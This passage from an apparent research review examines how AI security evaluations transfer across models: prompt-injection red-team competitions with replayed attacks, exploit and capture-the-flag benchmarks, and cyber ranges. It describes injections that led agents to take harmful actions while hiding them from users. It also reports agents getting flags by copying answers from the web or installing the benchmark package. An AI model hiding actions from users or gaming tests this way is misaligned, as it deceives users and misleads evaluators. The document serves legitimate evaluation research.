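The published studies differ widely in how they sample and score a model's responses. Meade and colleagues took one response of up to 64 tokens (roughly 50 words), generated by always choosing the most likely next token. Angell and colleagues sampled ten responses of up to 384 tokens with some randomness and used the best one to measure success on the target. Chang and colleagues took 20 responses of up to 512 tokens and used the average. Transfer rates from these studies therefore can't be compared with each other, even if the attack and the model are the same.

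Some models answer harmful requests without any attack. Koala-7B, an imitation-trained model in Meade and colleagues' study, answered 32% of the requests in one standard set this way. Researchers who ignored this would count those responses as transfer. Meade and colleagues subtract the rate at which a model answers without an attack, while Ball and colleagues leave such requests out of their charts comparing models.

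The choice of attacks also affects the measured success rate. *JailBound* includes two sets of attacks developed on the same source model, and their success rates differ by 9 to 19 percentage points on each of the seven small Llama and Qwen models.

Contamination can also lower a jailbreak's success rate, because a model may have learned to refuse the particular prompts in a public benchmark. Chang and colleagues removed prompts that overlapped with their models' safety training. Xu and colleagues could not inspect the training data of commercial models, so they ran two further experiments. They concluded that exposure to the benchmark did not explain why some newer models resisted more attacks.

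## Attacks from public competitions replayed on other models

A public competition invites hundreds of people to invent attacks, and the organisers can later replay the successful ones on other models. Much of the evidence from these replays concerns *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else, such as an email, a web page or a code file. In a jailbreak, the user is usually the one trying to make the model misbehave, but in an indirect prompt injection the user does nothing wrong and may never notice the attack (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*).

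### How a competition collects attacks

The security company Gray Swan, with support from AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute, ran the two competitions with the most detailed transfer results. The organisers wrote scenarios, each with an agent, some tools and a harmful outcome that the agent should prevent. Contestants chose a scenario and an unidentified model, wrote an attack and saw the response at once. They could revise the attack as often as they liked. Programs and AI judges decided which attacks counted.

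*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), argues that competitions are useful because real attackers keep inventing attacks and tailoring them to their targets, which a fixed test can't imitate. However, the organisers can't control who attacks each model or how much effort they put in. In the second competition, 50 of the 464 participants accounted for about 88% of the activity.

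### The 2025 competition

During one month in March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break rules in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 of the attempts, about 3.4%, succeeded. Some scenarios required indirect injections, and others required messages typed directly to the agent.

The organisers then ran attacks found on one model against the others. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, attacks worked best on the model they came from. Attacks found on robust models, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, transferred to other models more often than attacks found on less robust ones. Models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses, and o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B were vulnerable to attacks from most sources. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security* (2025), Andy Zou, one of the organisers, put the transfer rate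 at 15% to 50% "depending on the model", without saying whether that meant the source or the target.

Some attacks took several messages. To replay these, the organisers gave the target model the conversation up to its final stage, including the source model's earlier replies. This may have raised the transfer rate, because a target that would have refused the first message had no opportunity to do so.

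### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The second competition avoided this problem by allowing only one injection per attempt. Over three weeks, its 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and didn't reveal it in its final reply to the user.

Contestants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, information that real attackers usually lack. The organisers also asked developers to turn off any extra filters around their models. The results therefore describe the models alone, under conditions that favour the attacker.

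Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants succeeded against Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the main results, and against Gemini in all 37. These rates count every failed draft as an attempt, so they aren't home success rates in the strict sense.

For the replay, Dziemian and colleagues sampled up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They ran each attack once on each of the 13 original models and two others, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 that doesn't reason before answering. Four models can't process images, so they received only the 2,449 attacks that don't require image processing.

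| Model the attacks came from | Attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 50% or more, when rerun | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | At least 12% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1% to 5% | Over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that had beaten the most robust model worked on many other models, while attacks that had beaten a vulnerable model rarely worked on robust ones. Some of this difference is due to the targets, since almost any attack does better on a weak model. But the source model matters even when the target stays the same. On Gemini 3 Pro, the full set of attacks succeeded 16% of the time, compared with at least 44% for attacks that had beaten Opus.

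Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses, while attacks on vulnerable models often rely on simpler tricks. The asymmetry could also arise if all models had the same weakness to different degrees. For example, among ten attacks with strengths from 1 to 10, only 9 and 10 might beat a robust model, while 4 and above beat a weak one. Both attacks that beat the robust model would also beat the weak one, but only two of the seven that beat the weak model would beat the robust one. The matrix alone can't show which explanation is right.

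The average success rate for each target depends heavily on the source of the attacks. Of the 2,679 attacks, 344 had originally succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in the competition and only 44 against Opus, so the averages mostly describe attacks that worked on vulnerable models. Each target's average also includes the attacks that originally succeeded against it. The full set succeeded on Opus 2.5% of the time, or about 67 times, and at least 22 of those successes came from the 44 attacks that had already worked on Opus. Without those 44 attacks, the rate on Opus would be at most about 1.7%.

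### Why past successes do better than new attempts but still fail

Replay rates exceed competition rates because the organisers replay only past successes. Suppose contestants try 1,000 different attacks on a model. Thirty are strong and work 60% of the time, and the other 970 work 1% of the time. About 18 strong attacks and 10 weak ones succeed, for a competition rate of 2.8%. If the organisers rerun those 28 attacks on the same model, about 11 succeed, or 39%. The rate rises because selecting past successes increases the share of strong attacks from 3% to 64%.

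The same example shows why attacks can fail on their own source model. Ten of the 28 attacks were weak ones that succeeded by chance, and even the strong ones fail 40% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues ran each attack only once per model and recommend repeated runs in future.

Attacks from Opus succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on other models. If their rerun rate on Opus was close to its 50% minimum, they were nearly as effective on other models, and sometimes more so. But replay rates don't include the attempts needed to find the attacks. At the competition's rates, one success took about 200 attempts on Opus and 12 on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

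Selection can also change how models rank. Gemini 2.5 Pro was by far the most vulnerable model in the competition, but the replayed attacks succeeded more often against Qwen3 VL (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%) than against Gemini (45%). The mix of scenarios may partly explain this. Gemini was especially weak when operating a computer through its screen, where 16.2% of competition attempts succeeded, but only about 9% of the replayed attacks were of this kind.

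### How much 44 attacks can show

The range of 44% to 81% comes from only 44 attacks, so each rate in it is uncertain. The *Wilson interval* is a standard way to express this uncertainty. For an observed success rate p in n trials, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If the trials are independent, intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time.

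Nineteen successes in 44 tries is a rate of 43.2%, close to the bottom of the published range. The published minimum of 44% probably comes from a model that received fewer attacks because it can't process images, since no whole number of successes out of 44 rounds to 44%. With p = 0.432 and n = 44, the interval is centred on 0.476/1.087, or 43.7%, with a margin of 0.153/1.087, or 14.0 percentage points, on each side, so it runs from about 30% to 58%.

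Near the top of the range, 36 successes in 44 tries would give an interval of about 68% to 90%. If none of the 276 attacks from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus, the interval there is 0% to 1.4%. The two intervals don't overlap, so the most and least affected targets probably differ. Small samples therefore can't account for the asymmetry, although they make the exact rates unreliable.

The formula assumes that the attacks are independent, and they probably aren't. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, so they counted two attacks that differed by one word as separate attacks. One group contained 63 nearly identical successful attacks, all from one participant, covering 21 scenarios and nine models. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns of the same problem in other collections of attacks. If the 44 attacks from Opus held only as much information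 as 22 independent ones, the interval around 43% would widen to about 25% to 63%.

### Ideas carried from one model to another

Participants could take an attack that worked on one model and adapt it for the next. If someone refined an attack on several weaker models before it succeeded on Opus, its success on those weaker models in the replay would look like transfer, even though the attack was partly developed on them. This probably affects attacks collected against robust models most, since participants had reason to attack those models with ideas that had worked elsewhere.

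Gemini 3 Pro provides a partial check, because it wasn't in the competition and nobody could have adapted an attack to it there. The attacks from Opus still succeeded on it at least 44% of the time, so reuse can't account for all the transfer. However, Gemini 3 Pro may share weaknesses with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was in the competition. The organisers could measure the effect of reuse directly by recording the order in which each person tried the models and separately replaying the attacks they wrote before trying a second one.

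### Robust sources and similar models

The competitions suggest that attacks transfer best from robust models, whereas Angell and colleagues found that similarity between models helps predict transfer. These findings are compatible because an attack that beats a robust model is probably strong, and Angell and colleagues also found that an attack's strength on one model helps predict its success on another. Similarity helps predict which targets a given attack will beat, though it can't explain why attacks from Opus work on Qwen3 VL but not vice versa.

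In the Arena, apart from attacks developed against Opus itself, only those developed against Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on Opus more than 10% of the time. Both predictors fit this result, since Sonnet comes from the same developer as Opus and was also robust, with an attack success rate of 1.0% in the competition. Claude Haiku 4.5 is in the same family and had a rate of 1.3%, but attacks developed against it didn't pass 10% on Opus, so a shared developer isn't enough to ensure high transfer.

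Neither competition can show how much each predictor of transfer adds. Their organisers compared models only by developer or family, since outsiders can't measure the internal similarity of closed models. A fairer comparison would first account for how strong each source's attacks are and how vulnerable each target is, then check whether attacks still transfer unusually well between similar models.

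### Later competitions and newer models

The models in both competitions are now old, but Gray Swan has continued to collect attacks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the Arena up to August 2026. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) reported a relaunch in October with $300,000 in prizes. In a broader competition in November, 0.3% of attempts succeeded on the most robust model and 11.4% on the least robust, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

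Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports results on 1,130 replayed attacks from a later round of the Arena, selected because they had transferred well. Anthropic had stopped reporting results on the attacks from the 2025 competition because its models had resisted nearly all of them for several releases. The table shows the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
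|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Selecting for transfer makes these attacks stronger than a typical successful attack from the competition, so their success rates don't estimate how often new attacks in general would work. The selection also favours weaknesses that many models share and could miss one that only Opus 5 has. Anthropic says its result for Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't comparable with the others because contestants had attacked that model in the round that supplied the attacks. Gemini's score therefore partly measures how well attacks work on a model they were developed against, while the scores of models outside the competition measure only transfer.

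Anthropic warns that a fixed set of attacks can give false confidence, and also tested Opus 5 with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that adapts its attacks. Gray Swan had optimised Shade against earlier models on the same 40 coding scenarios. With 200 attempts per scenario, Shade succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 when Opus 5 reasoned before answering, although only 0.56% of all attempts worked. The scenarios and number of attempts differ from those in the replay, so comparing the two results doesn't measure the benefit of adapting. The Shade results do show that a model with a 2% attack success rate in the replay can still be vulnerable to a persistent attacker in many scenarios.

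### What the organisers published

Publishing the attacks from the Arena competition would let other researchers check the results, but it could also help someone attack real systems. The organisers therefore released only 95 of the attacks, along with the scenarios and judging software. All 95 had worked on Qwen3 VL, whose weights are public, and none had transferred to a closed model. The British and American government institutes received the full dataset. Each participating AI developer received the attacks on its own models and on open models, to help it build defences, and the organisers offered to run the full set for others on request.

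Withholding most of the attacks also limits contamination, although developers can still train on the attacks they received.

The public attacks make up about a third of the 276 attacks from Qwen3 VL in the replay. They are a poor sample for studying transfer because the organisers chose them for having failed on closed models, so using them to estimate the rate of transfer to those models would give too low a figure.

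An attack that fails once on each closed model may still work on another attempt. The replay included ten closed models. If an attack had an independent 10% chance of working on each, it would fail on all ten about 35% of the time and could pass the organisers' check. Running each attack several times before release would catch more of these cases, but it couldn't rule out success on models released later.

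## Cyber benchmarks compared with one another

In most cyber evaluations, evaluators use an AI agent's score on one set of hacking tasks to judge how it would do on other tasks or against real software. Organisers of prompt-injection competitions, by contrast, replay attacks on new targets.

In a *capture-the-flag* (CTF) puzzle, the agent must recover a hidden string, called a flag, from a program, file or website that someone built to be broken into. In an exploit-development test, the agent is given a known flaw in real software and must produce a working attack that uses it. In an open-ended test, the agent is given a real product and a goal, and must find its own way in.

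*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 81 papers and concludes that puzzle-style tests tend to overestimate what agents can do in the real world. It adds that pass-or-fail scores can't show whether an agent is good at hacking or only well suited to one benchmark.

### One model on several suites

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, ran the same three suites on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Atomic Challenges has 22 small tasks, CyScenarioBench has ten long attack scenarios, and FrontierCyber has 226 challenges on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. The table shows success rates from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

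| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Small tasks, network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Small tasks, vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Small tasks, evasion | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Real systems, all challenges | 15% (34 of 226) | 38% (86 of 226) |
| Real systems, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real systems, Hard | 17% | 39% |
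| Real systems, Elite | 0% | 0% |

Results on the small tasks are a poor guide to results on the other benchmarks. Sol already succeeded on 94% of the network tasks, so Astra could gain at most six points there, while the number of real-system challenges solved rose from 34 to 86. On evasion, Astra could have gained 49 points but gained only one, so a high starting score can't explain that result.

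Irregular sorted the real-system challenges by predicted difficulty, but the models' success rates didn't always fall as predicted difficulty rose. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Astra solved none of the Elite challenges, but this is limited evidence because there were only seven. The 95% Wilson interval for that result runs from 0% to 35%, so Astra's true success rate on such challenges could be close to its rate on Hard ones.

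More effort might also change that result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that let Astra use up to 64 helper agents against a widely used browser. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and after another 12 hours it had one on the official release. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but the two findings are compatible because the targets and resources differed.

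A test on real software can also be easier than attacking that software in ordinary use. In one FrontierCyber challenge, Astra broke into a browser's JavaScript engine, the part that runs code from web pages. But Irregular had switched off the sandbox that normally confines such code. An attacker would need a second flaw to escape the sandbox and take over an ordinary browser.

The size of the gap between models also depends on which score is used. Astra's average success rate on the multi-stage scenarios was 59%, and it solved nine of the ten at least once. Sol averaged 27% and solved six. Astra's result is therefore more than twice Sol's when measured by average success rate, but only one and a half times Sol's when measured by scenarios solved at least once.

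Comparing two models from one developer can't show whether suites rank models the same way, because the newer model is likely to score higher on most of them. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes a model from Anthropic, which allows a slightly better check. ExploitBench and ExploitGym test exploit development, and SRE-Bench tests whether an agent can work out what a program does without its source code.

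| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100% | 78.5% | 70% |
| ExploitGym | 42.4% | 30.3% | 22.0% |
| SRE-Bench | 88.0% | 55.9% | 12.5% |

The models rank in the same order on all three benchmarks, but the gaps between their scores vary. Opus 5 achieves 89% of Sol's score on ExploitBench but only 22% on SRE-Bench, so an evaluator who knew only the ExploitBench scores would greatly overestimate Opus 5's ability at reverse engineering. Refusals may account for some of this variation, because a model that declines a task scores zero on it, and OpenAI ran its own models on the two exploit benchmarks without their production safeguards.

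### Two exploit benchmarks that disagree

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, both of which test turning known flaws into attacks. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 known bugs in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. For each bug, the agent receives the patch that fixed it and tries to demonstrate up to 16 capabilities, from running the faulty code to making the engine execute code of the agent's choosing.

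When the benchmark launched in May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available, achieved code execution on 18 of the 41 bugs. GPT-5.5 was the only one of the eight public models to achieve it, on one bug, and only when it ran inside OpenAI's own coding tool.

Four months later, OpenAI reported Astra's result on a different scale. For each bug, a model's score is the share of the 16 capabilities that it demonstrates across five attempts, or 100% if any attempt achieves code execution. A model weaker than Astra can therefore score far above its code-execution rate. For example, a model that achieves code execution on 2 of 20 bugs and demonstrates half the capabilities on each of the other 18 has a code-execution rate of 10% but a score of 55%. Astra's score of 100% means that it achieved code execution on all 41 bugs, because no bug earns full credit without it.

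ExploitGym gives no partial credit, and it counts a success only if an AI judge confirms that the agent used the intended flaw. Its 869 challenges include flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and ordinary programs. The 58-point gap between Astra's two scores reflects both the different tasks and ExploitGym's stricter rule about the intended flaw. Partial credit can't explain the gap, since Astra achieved code execution on every ExploitBench bug.

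### Old bugs and new ones

OpenAI doubted its own perfect score because the test might be contaminated, so it built a second set of 20 V8 vulnerabilities, all disclosed more recently (*Path to Astra*, 2026). According to the system card, the new bugs became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends.

The system card gives an example of the problem with the older set. Astra received the description and patch for one bug but failed to exploit it. It then recalled a different known vulnerability in the same version of V8 and used it to achieve code execution.

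Lee and Brumley had tried to prevent a simpler kind of recall. Their grader rearranges the program's memory in each of three rounds, so an attack that relies on fixed memory addresses copied from a published write-up fails. An audit of the main runs found 429 submissions with fixed addresses, none of which earned credit. But the grader checks whether the agent achieved a capability, not which bug it used, so an agent can still earn full credit by adapting a remembered attack on a different bug. Lee and Brumley also saw agents use techniques learned in training, much as a human expert would, and they don't claim to have ruled out memorisation.

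The scores on the two sets come from OpenAI.

| | Original ExploitBench | Set from June to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs | 41 | 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |

Astra's fall from 100% to 39% may not be due to contamination alone, because the tests differ in other ways. The newer test requires code execution in official Chrome releases as well as in V8 alone. It also seems to give no partial credit, which would contribute to Sol's fall but not to Astra's. The newer percentages are probably averages over several runs, since they don't correspond to whole numbers of bugs (5.5% of 20 is 1.1), whereas the original score combines the best results of five attempts. OpenAI adds that some of the 20 bugs may not allow code execution, in which case no model could reach 100%.

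The benchmark also stops a run after 300 turns, each consisting of some reasoning and one action, and OpenAI says this limit held Sol back. Sol scored 5.5% under the benchmark's limits and 11.5% with fewer limits.

### What a second model can reveal

Sol's scores help to some extent in separating contamination from difficulty. Suppose contamination inflates a model's score on the old set, and the new set would be harder even for a model that had memorised nothing. Then

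fall in score = inflation on the old set + added difficulty

Astra fell by 61 points and Sol by 73. If the added difficulty lowered both models' scores by the same number of points, Sol's old score was inflated by 12 points more than Astra's. With Sol's less limited score of 11.5%, the difference is 6 points. Either way, there is no sign that contamination helped Astra more than it helped Sol.

The subtraction can't show how much contamination raised both scores, because there are two equations and three unknowns (Astra's inflation, Sol's inflation and how much harder the new set is). The figures fit inflation of 0 points for Astra and 12 for Sol if the new set is 61 points harder, but they fit 40 and 52 equally well if it is 21 points harder.

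The assumption of equal difficulty is also doubtful. A weaker model may lose more when tasks get harder, and Sol's old score probably included partial credit that the new set doesn't give. Both would make Sol look more contaminated than it is. Astra had reached the top of the old scale, so it might have scored just as well on a somewhat harder version. In that case, its drop in score would understate how much harder the new set is.

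A better comparison would use a model whose training data ended before anyone disclosed the bugs in either set. Training on the bugs could not have inflated its score on the original set, so any drop on the new set would measure only the added difficulty, provided the evaluator scored both sets by the same rules. But such a model would be old, and even the public models of May 2026 almost never achieved code execution on the original bugs, so its score would start too close to zero to drop measurably.

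Other results count against the idea that Astra relies mainly on memory. While working on the newer set, it found and used two previously unreported vulnerabilities. It also solved 88.0% of SRE-Bench's 262 tasks in a single attempt, although they were made from 19 privately written programs. A model can score well on new material, and a low score there isn't enough to show contamination.

Recall does not always make a score misleading. Many systems run old software with known flaws, and an attacker who remembers an exploit for one of those flaws can use it. The original ExploitBench may be the more relevant test for those systems, while the newer set is more informative about software whose flaws have only just become public.

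### PrimeVul, an earlier collapse

Something similar happened in 2024 in research on vulnerability detection, where a model judges whether a piece of code contains a security flaw. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* that a leading model with seven billion parameters scored 68.26% on BigVul, an established dataset, but 3.09% on PrimeVul, which they had built themselves. For PrimeVul, they labelled the code more accurately, removed duplicates and put newer code in the test set than in the training set.

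The scores are *F1* scores, which combine the share of flaws that a detector finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. F1 depends on how common flaws are in the test. A detector that finds 80% of flaws and wrongly flags 5% of safe code has an F1 of 71% if 10% of the code is flawed, and 47% if only 3% is. A change in how common flaws are can't explain a fall to an F1 of 3%, but it is one reason the fall doesn't measure memorisation alone. Better labels and the removal of duplicates also changed the task.

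The 3% figure is weak evidence about current models, which can run a program to check whether a suspected flaw is real. SEC-bench Pro, a benchmark of 183 vulnerabilities in browsers' JavaScript engines, requires an agent to produce an input that triggers the flaw. OpenAI reports scores of 85.4% for Astra and 79.1% for Sol. Those vulnerabilities are public too, so contamination could have raised both scores.

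### Live puzzle competitions

Organisers of capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions write new puzzles for each event, so no model can have seen the answers in training. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) compared AI agents' results in five live competitions in 2025 with results on 180 puzzles from 2017 to 2023. The agents combined three models with two frameworks, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, which let a model run commands and see the results. Each agent had up to three attempts per puzzle, at about $3 each.

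| Model and framework | Old puzzles | Live puzzles | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, EnIGMA | 19.44% | 9.66% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1, D-CIPHER | 14.44% | 5.11% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, EnIGMA | 17.22% | 6.82% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, D-CIPHER | 12.78% | 5.68% | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, EnIGMA | 12.22% | 5.11% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, D-CIPHER | 10.56% | 5.11% | 52% |

Average success fell from 14.4% on old puzzles to 6.3% on live ones. Lee and colleagues point out that the three models rank in the same order on both when scores are averaged over the two frameworks. With D-CIPHER alone, Gemini overtakes GPT-4.1 on live puzzles, by a margin of about one puzzle. Three of the six combinations of model and framework tie at 5.11% on live puzzles, although their scores on old puzzles range from 10.56% to 14.44%. At such low success rates, live competitions can't rank agents finely.

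The three models' scores fell by similar amounts, which is consistent with either harder puzzles or contamination that affected all three about equally. CTFtime, a website that rates competitions, gives the old and new events broadly similar weights, but these weights are a crude measure of difficulty. Lee and colleagues treat their evidence for contamination as suggestive.

They also looked for contamination by telling two of the models not to use prior knowledge of the puzzles. Successes fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. This is a weak test because chance could account for the drop, and the instruction to avoid any "pre-trained knowledge" might also have discouraged the models from using ordinary security knowledge.

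Newer models did much better against human competitors. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, entered GPT-5 in three live competitions (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025, *GPT-5 at CTFs*).

| Competition | GPT-5's rank | Teams it beat |
|---|---|---|
| ASIS CTF | 25th of 368 | 93% |
| corCTF | 49th of 474 | 90% |
| snakeCTF | 43rd of 518 | 92% |

Human results on the same puzzles provide a measure of difficulty that evaluators lack when they compare old puzzles with new ones. For example, GPT-5 took 35 minutes over a cryptography puzzle that only 32 of 368 teams solved. GPT-5 solved ten puzzles across the three events, but its rank doesn't give its success rate, because a team can finish near the top of a hard competition with many puzzles unsolved. The rank also depends on which teams are counted. The 368 teams at ASIS CTF are those that solved at least one puzzle,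 while 715 had registered.

People also helped GPT-5 with some puzzles by pasting the task into ChatGPT and, if the first solution failed, returning the error message. Reworr and colleagues say that the new puzzles rule out memorisation. That is true of the answers, but a model could still have learned the necessary trick from an older puzzle of the same type, as human players do.

### Flags without an exploit

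An agent can also find an old puzzle's answer during the test. When Lee and colleagues gave D-CIPHER a web search tool, its success rate on the old puzzles rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. In 63 of the 71 cheating attempts in the logs, the agent copied the flag from an outside source, and in the other eight it followed a published solution. One agent installed the benchmark's software package, which contained all the answers.

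Agents can take shortcuts in offline tests too. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined 1,435 attempts by six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on four sets of older puzzles. Two AI judges read the record of each attempt and looked for a genuine attack before the flag appeared. The table gives the medians across the six models, and its last column multiplies the other two to estimate how often an agent got the flag through a genuine attack.

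| Puzzle set | Flags recovered | Share backed by an exploit | Estimated real success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTFTiny | 86% | 86% | 74% |
| Hack The Box | 87% | 81% | 70% |
| InterCode-CTF | 79% | 64% | 51% |
| Cybench | 36% | 62% | 22% |

InterCode-CTF looks almost as easy as Hack The Box when models are scored only on flags, with a gap of 8 points between them. Requiring an exploit widens the gap to about 20 points. It also lowers every model's score by 17% to 23% and changes which models score highest. The correlation between model rankings with and without the requirement is 0.60 across all four sets and about zero on Hack The Box alone.

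Memorised answers don't seem to explain most of the missing exploits. Some flags were readable in the puzzle's files. Another 127 appeared first in a model's reasoning, and human reviewers judged that the model had worked out 115 of these and recalled nine, which is less than 1% of the 1,056 flags recovered. The method would miss a model that remembered a published solution and carried it out step by step, since the record would show a genuine attack. The judges' labels are also imperfect. In a sample of 92 attempts, security researchers agreed with 93.5% of the labels for genuine solves and 86.7% of those for flags that appeared without an exploit.

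### Agents trained on other puzzles

Training an agent on one set of puzzles and testing it on others comes closer to the transfer experiments with passwords, because it involves a real source population. In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained open models on simulated solutions to puzzles from 543 past competitions. To limit overlap, they left out every competition that had supplied puzzles to their three test sets. The test sets are at high-school (InterCode-CTF), university (NYU CTF Bench) and professional (Cybench) level. Each cell shows the success rate before and after training.

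| Model | InterCode-CTF | NYU CTF Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 65.9% to 82.4% | 4.7% to 13.5% | 5.0% to 17.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.1% to 71.4% | 4.7% to 9.9% | 10.0% to 15.0% |
| SWE-agent-LM 32B | 34.1% to 71.4% | 4.2% to 6.8% | 5.0% to 17.5% |
| SWE-agent-LM 7B | 0% to 46.2% | 0% to 4.7% | 0% to 7.5% |

Training raised every model's score on every set. Qwen3 gained the most points on the easiest set, but its score there rose by only a quarter, while its Cybench score more than tripled. Cybench has just 40 puzzles, so Qwen3 went from solving two to solving seven, with one attempt at each.

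Excluding the competitions keeps the test puzzles out of the new training data, but the original models may already have trained on them. Any memorised solutions would raise a model's score both before and after the new training, so they would have little effect on the measured gain unless the training made the model better at using them.

The gains may also come from familiarity with the format. The simulated solutions use the same command and response format as the agent software in the tests, so a model could improve by learning to operate the software without learning anything about security. The two SWE-agent-LM models show that this happens. Their developers had specialised them in fixing ordinary software bugs, and before the new training the smaller one scored zero everywhere because it failed to follow basic instructions. The larger one scored half as much as Qwen2.5 on InterCode-CTF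 before the training, but their scores were identical afterwards. Some of its extra improvement probably came from learning the format rather than security skills.

Learning the command format can't easily explain all of the improvement, though. Zhuo and colleagues also trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 on only a tenth of the puzzles. It scored 58.2% on InterCode-CTF, slightly below the 60.4% it scored before any of this training. With all the puzzles, it scored 73.6%. A tenth of the puzzles should have been enough to teach the format, so the later improvement suggests that the model learned something from their variety.

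However, more puzzles also meant more training, and the amount of training matters by itself. With the same puzzles, training on three simulated solutions per puzzle instead of one raised the model's score on NYU CTF Bench from 5.7% to 9.9%. A test in a different format would separate these explanations better. If a model trained on puzzles kept its gains with unfamiliar agent software, or on an exploit-development benchmark, the format could not explain those gains.

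None of these results gives a source drop or a target shortfall. Measuring these would require scores on unseen puzzles from the training competitions, and a second model trained on puzzles like those in each test set. The published gains compare a trained model with an untrained one, so they show that some skill transferred but not how much was lost in the transfer.

CTF-Dojo, another 2025 project, trained agents on 486 successful runs from a collection of 658 puzzles and reported gains of up to 11.6 percentage points. Milner and colleagues object that a run counted as successful if it produced the right flag, no matter how the agent found it. An agent trained on such runs could learn shortcuts as well as real attacks, and a benchmark that also checks only the flag would reward both.

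## From simulated networks to live systems

A puzzle or an exploit test measures one skill on one target, but breaking into an organisation takes many linked steps across several machines. In a cyber range, an agent must move through a whole simulated network, and getting stuck on one step can end the attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results on three such ranges in 2026.

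### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The agent starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, ending with the theft of data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The steps form nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), so evaluators can also score partial progress. Cooling Tower, the other early range, simulates an industrial control system. Neither range has active defenders, and setting off alerts carries no penalty.

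In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to solve The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos did not solve Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the office-computing part of the network, so the failure shows little about its skill with industrial equipment.

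OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also solved The Last Ones but not Cooling Tower. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the model's first result on The Last Ones as 2 successes in 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 3 in 10 and added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
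|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | Not solved |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not solved |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Two of the three models sometimes solved one range but never the other, so success on one range is weak evidence of success on another. With only ten attempts, the 95% Wilson intervals for 3 and 6 successes overlap (11% to 60% and 31% to 83%), so the newer Mythos might not be any better at The Last Ones. Its success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

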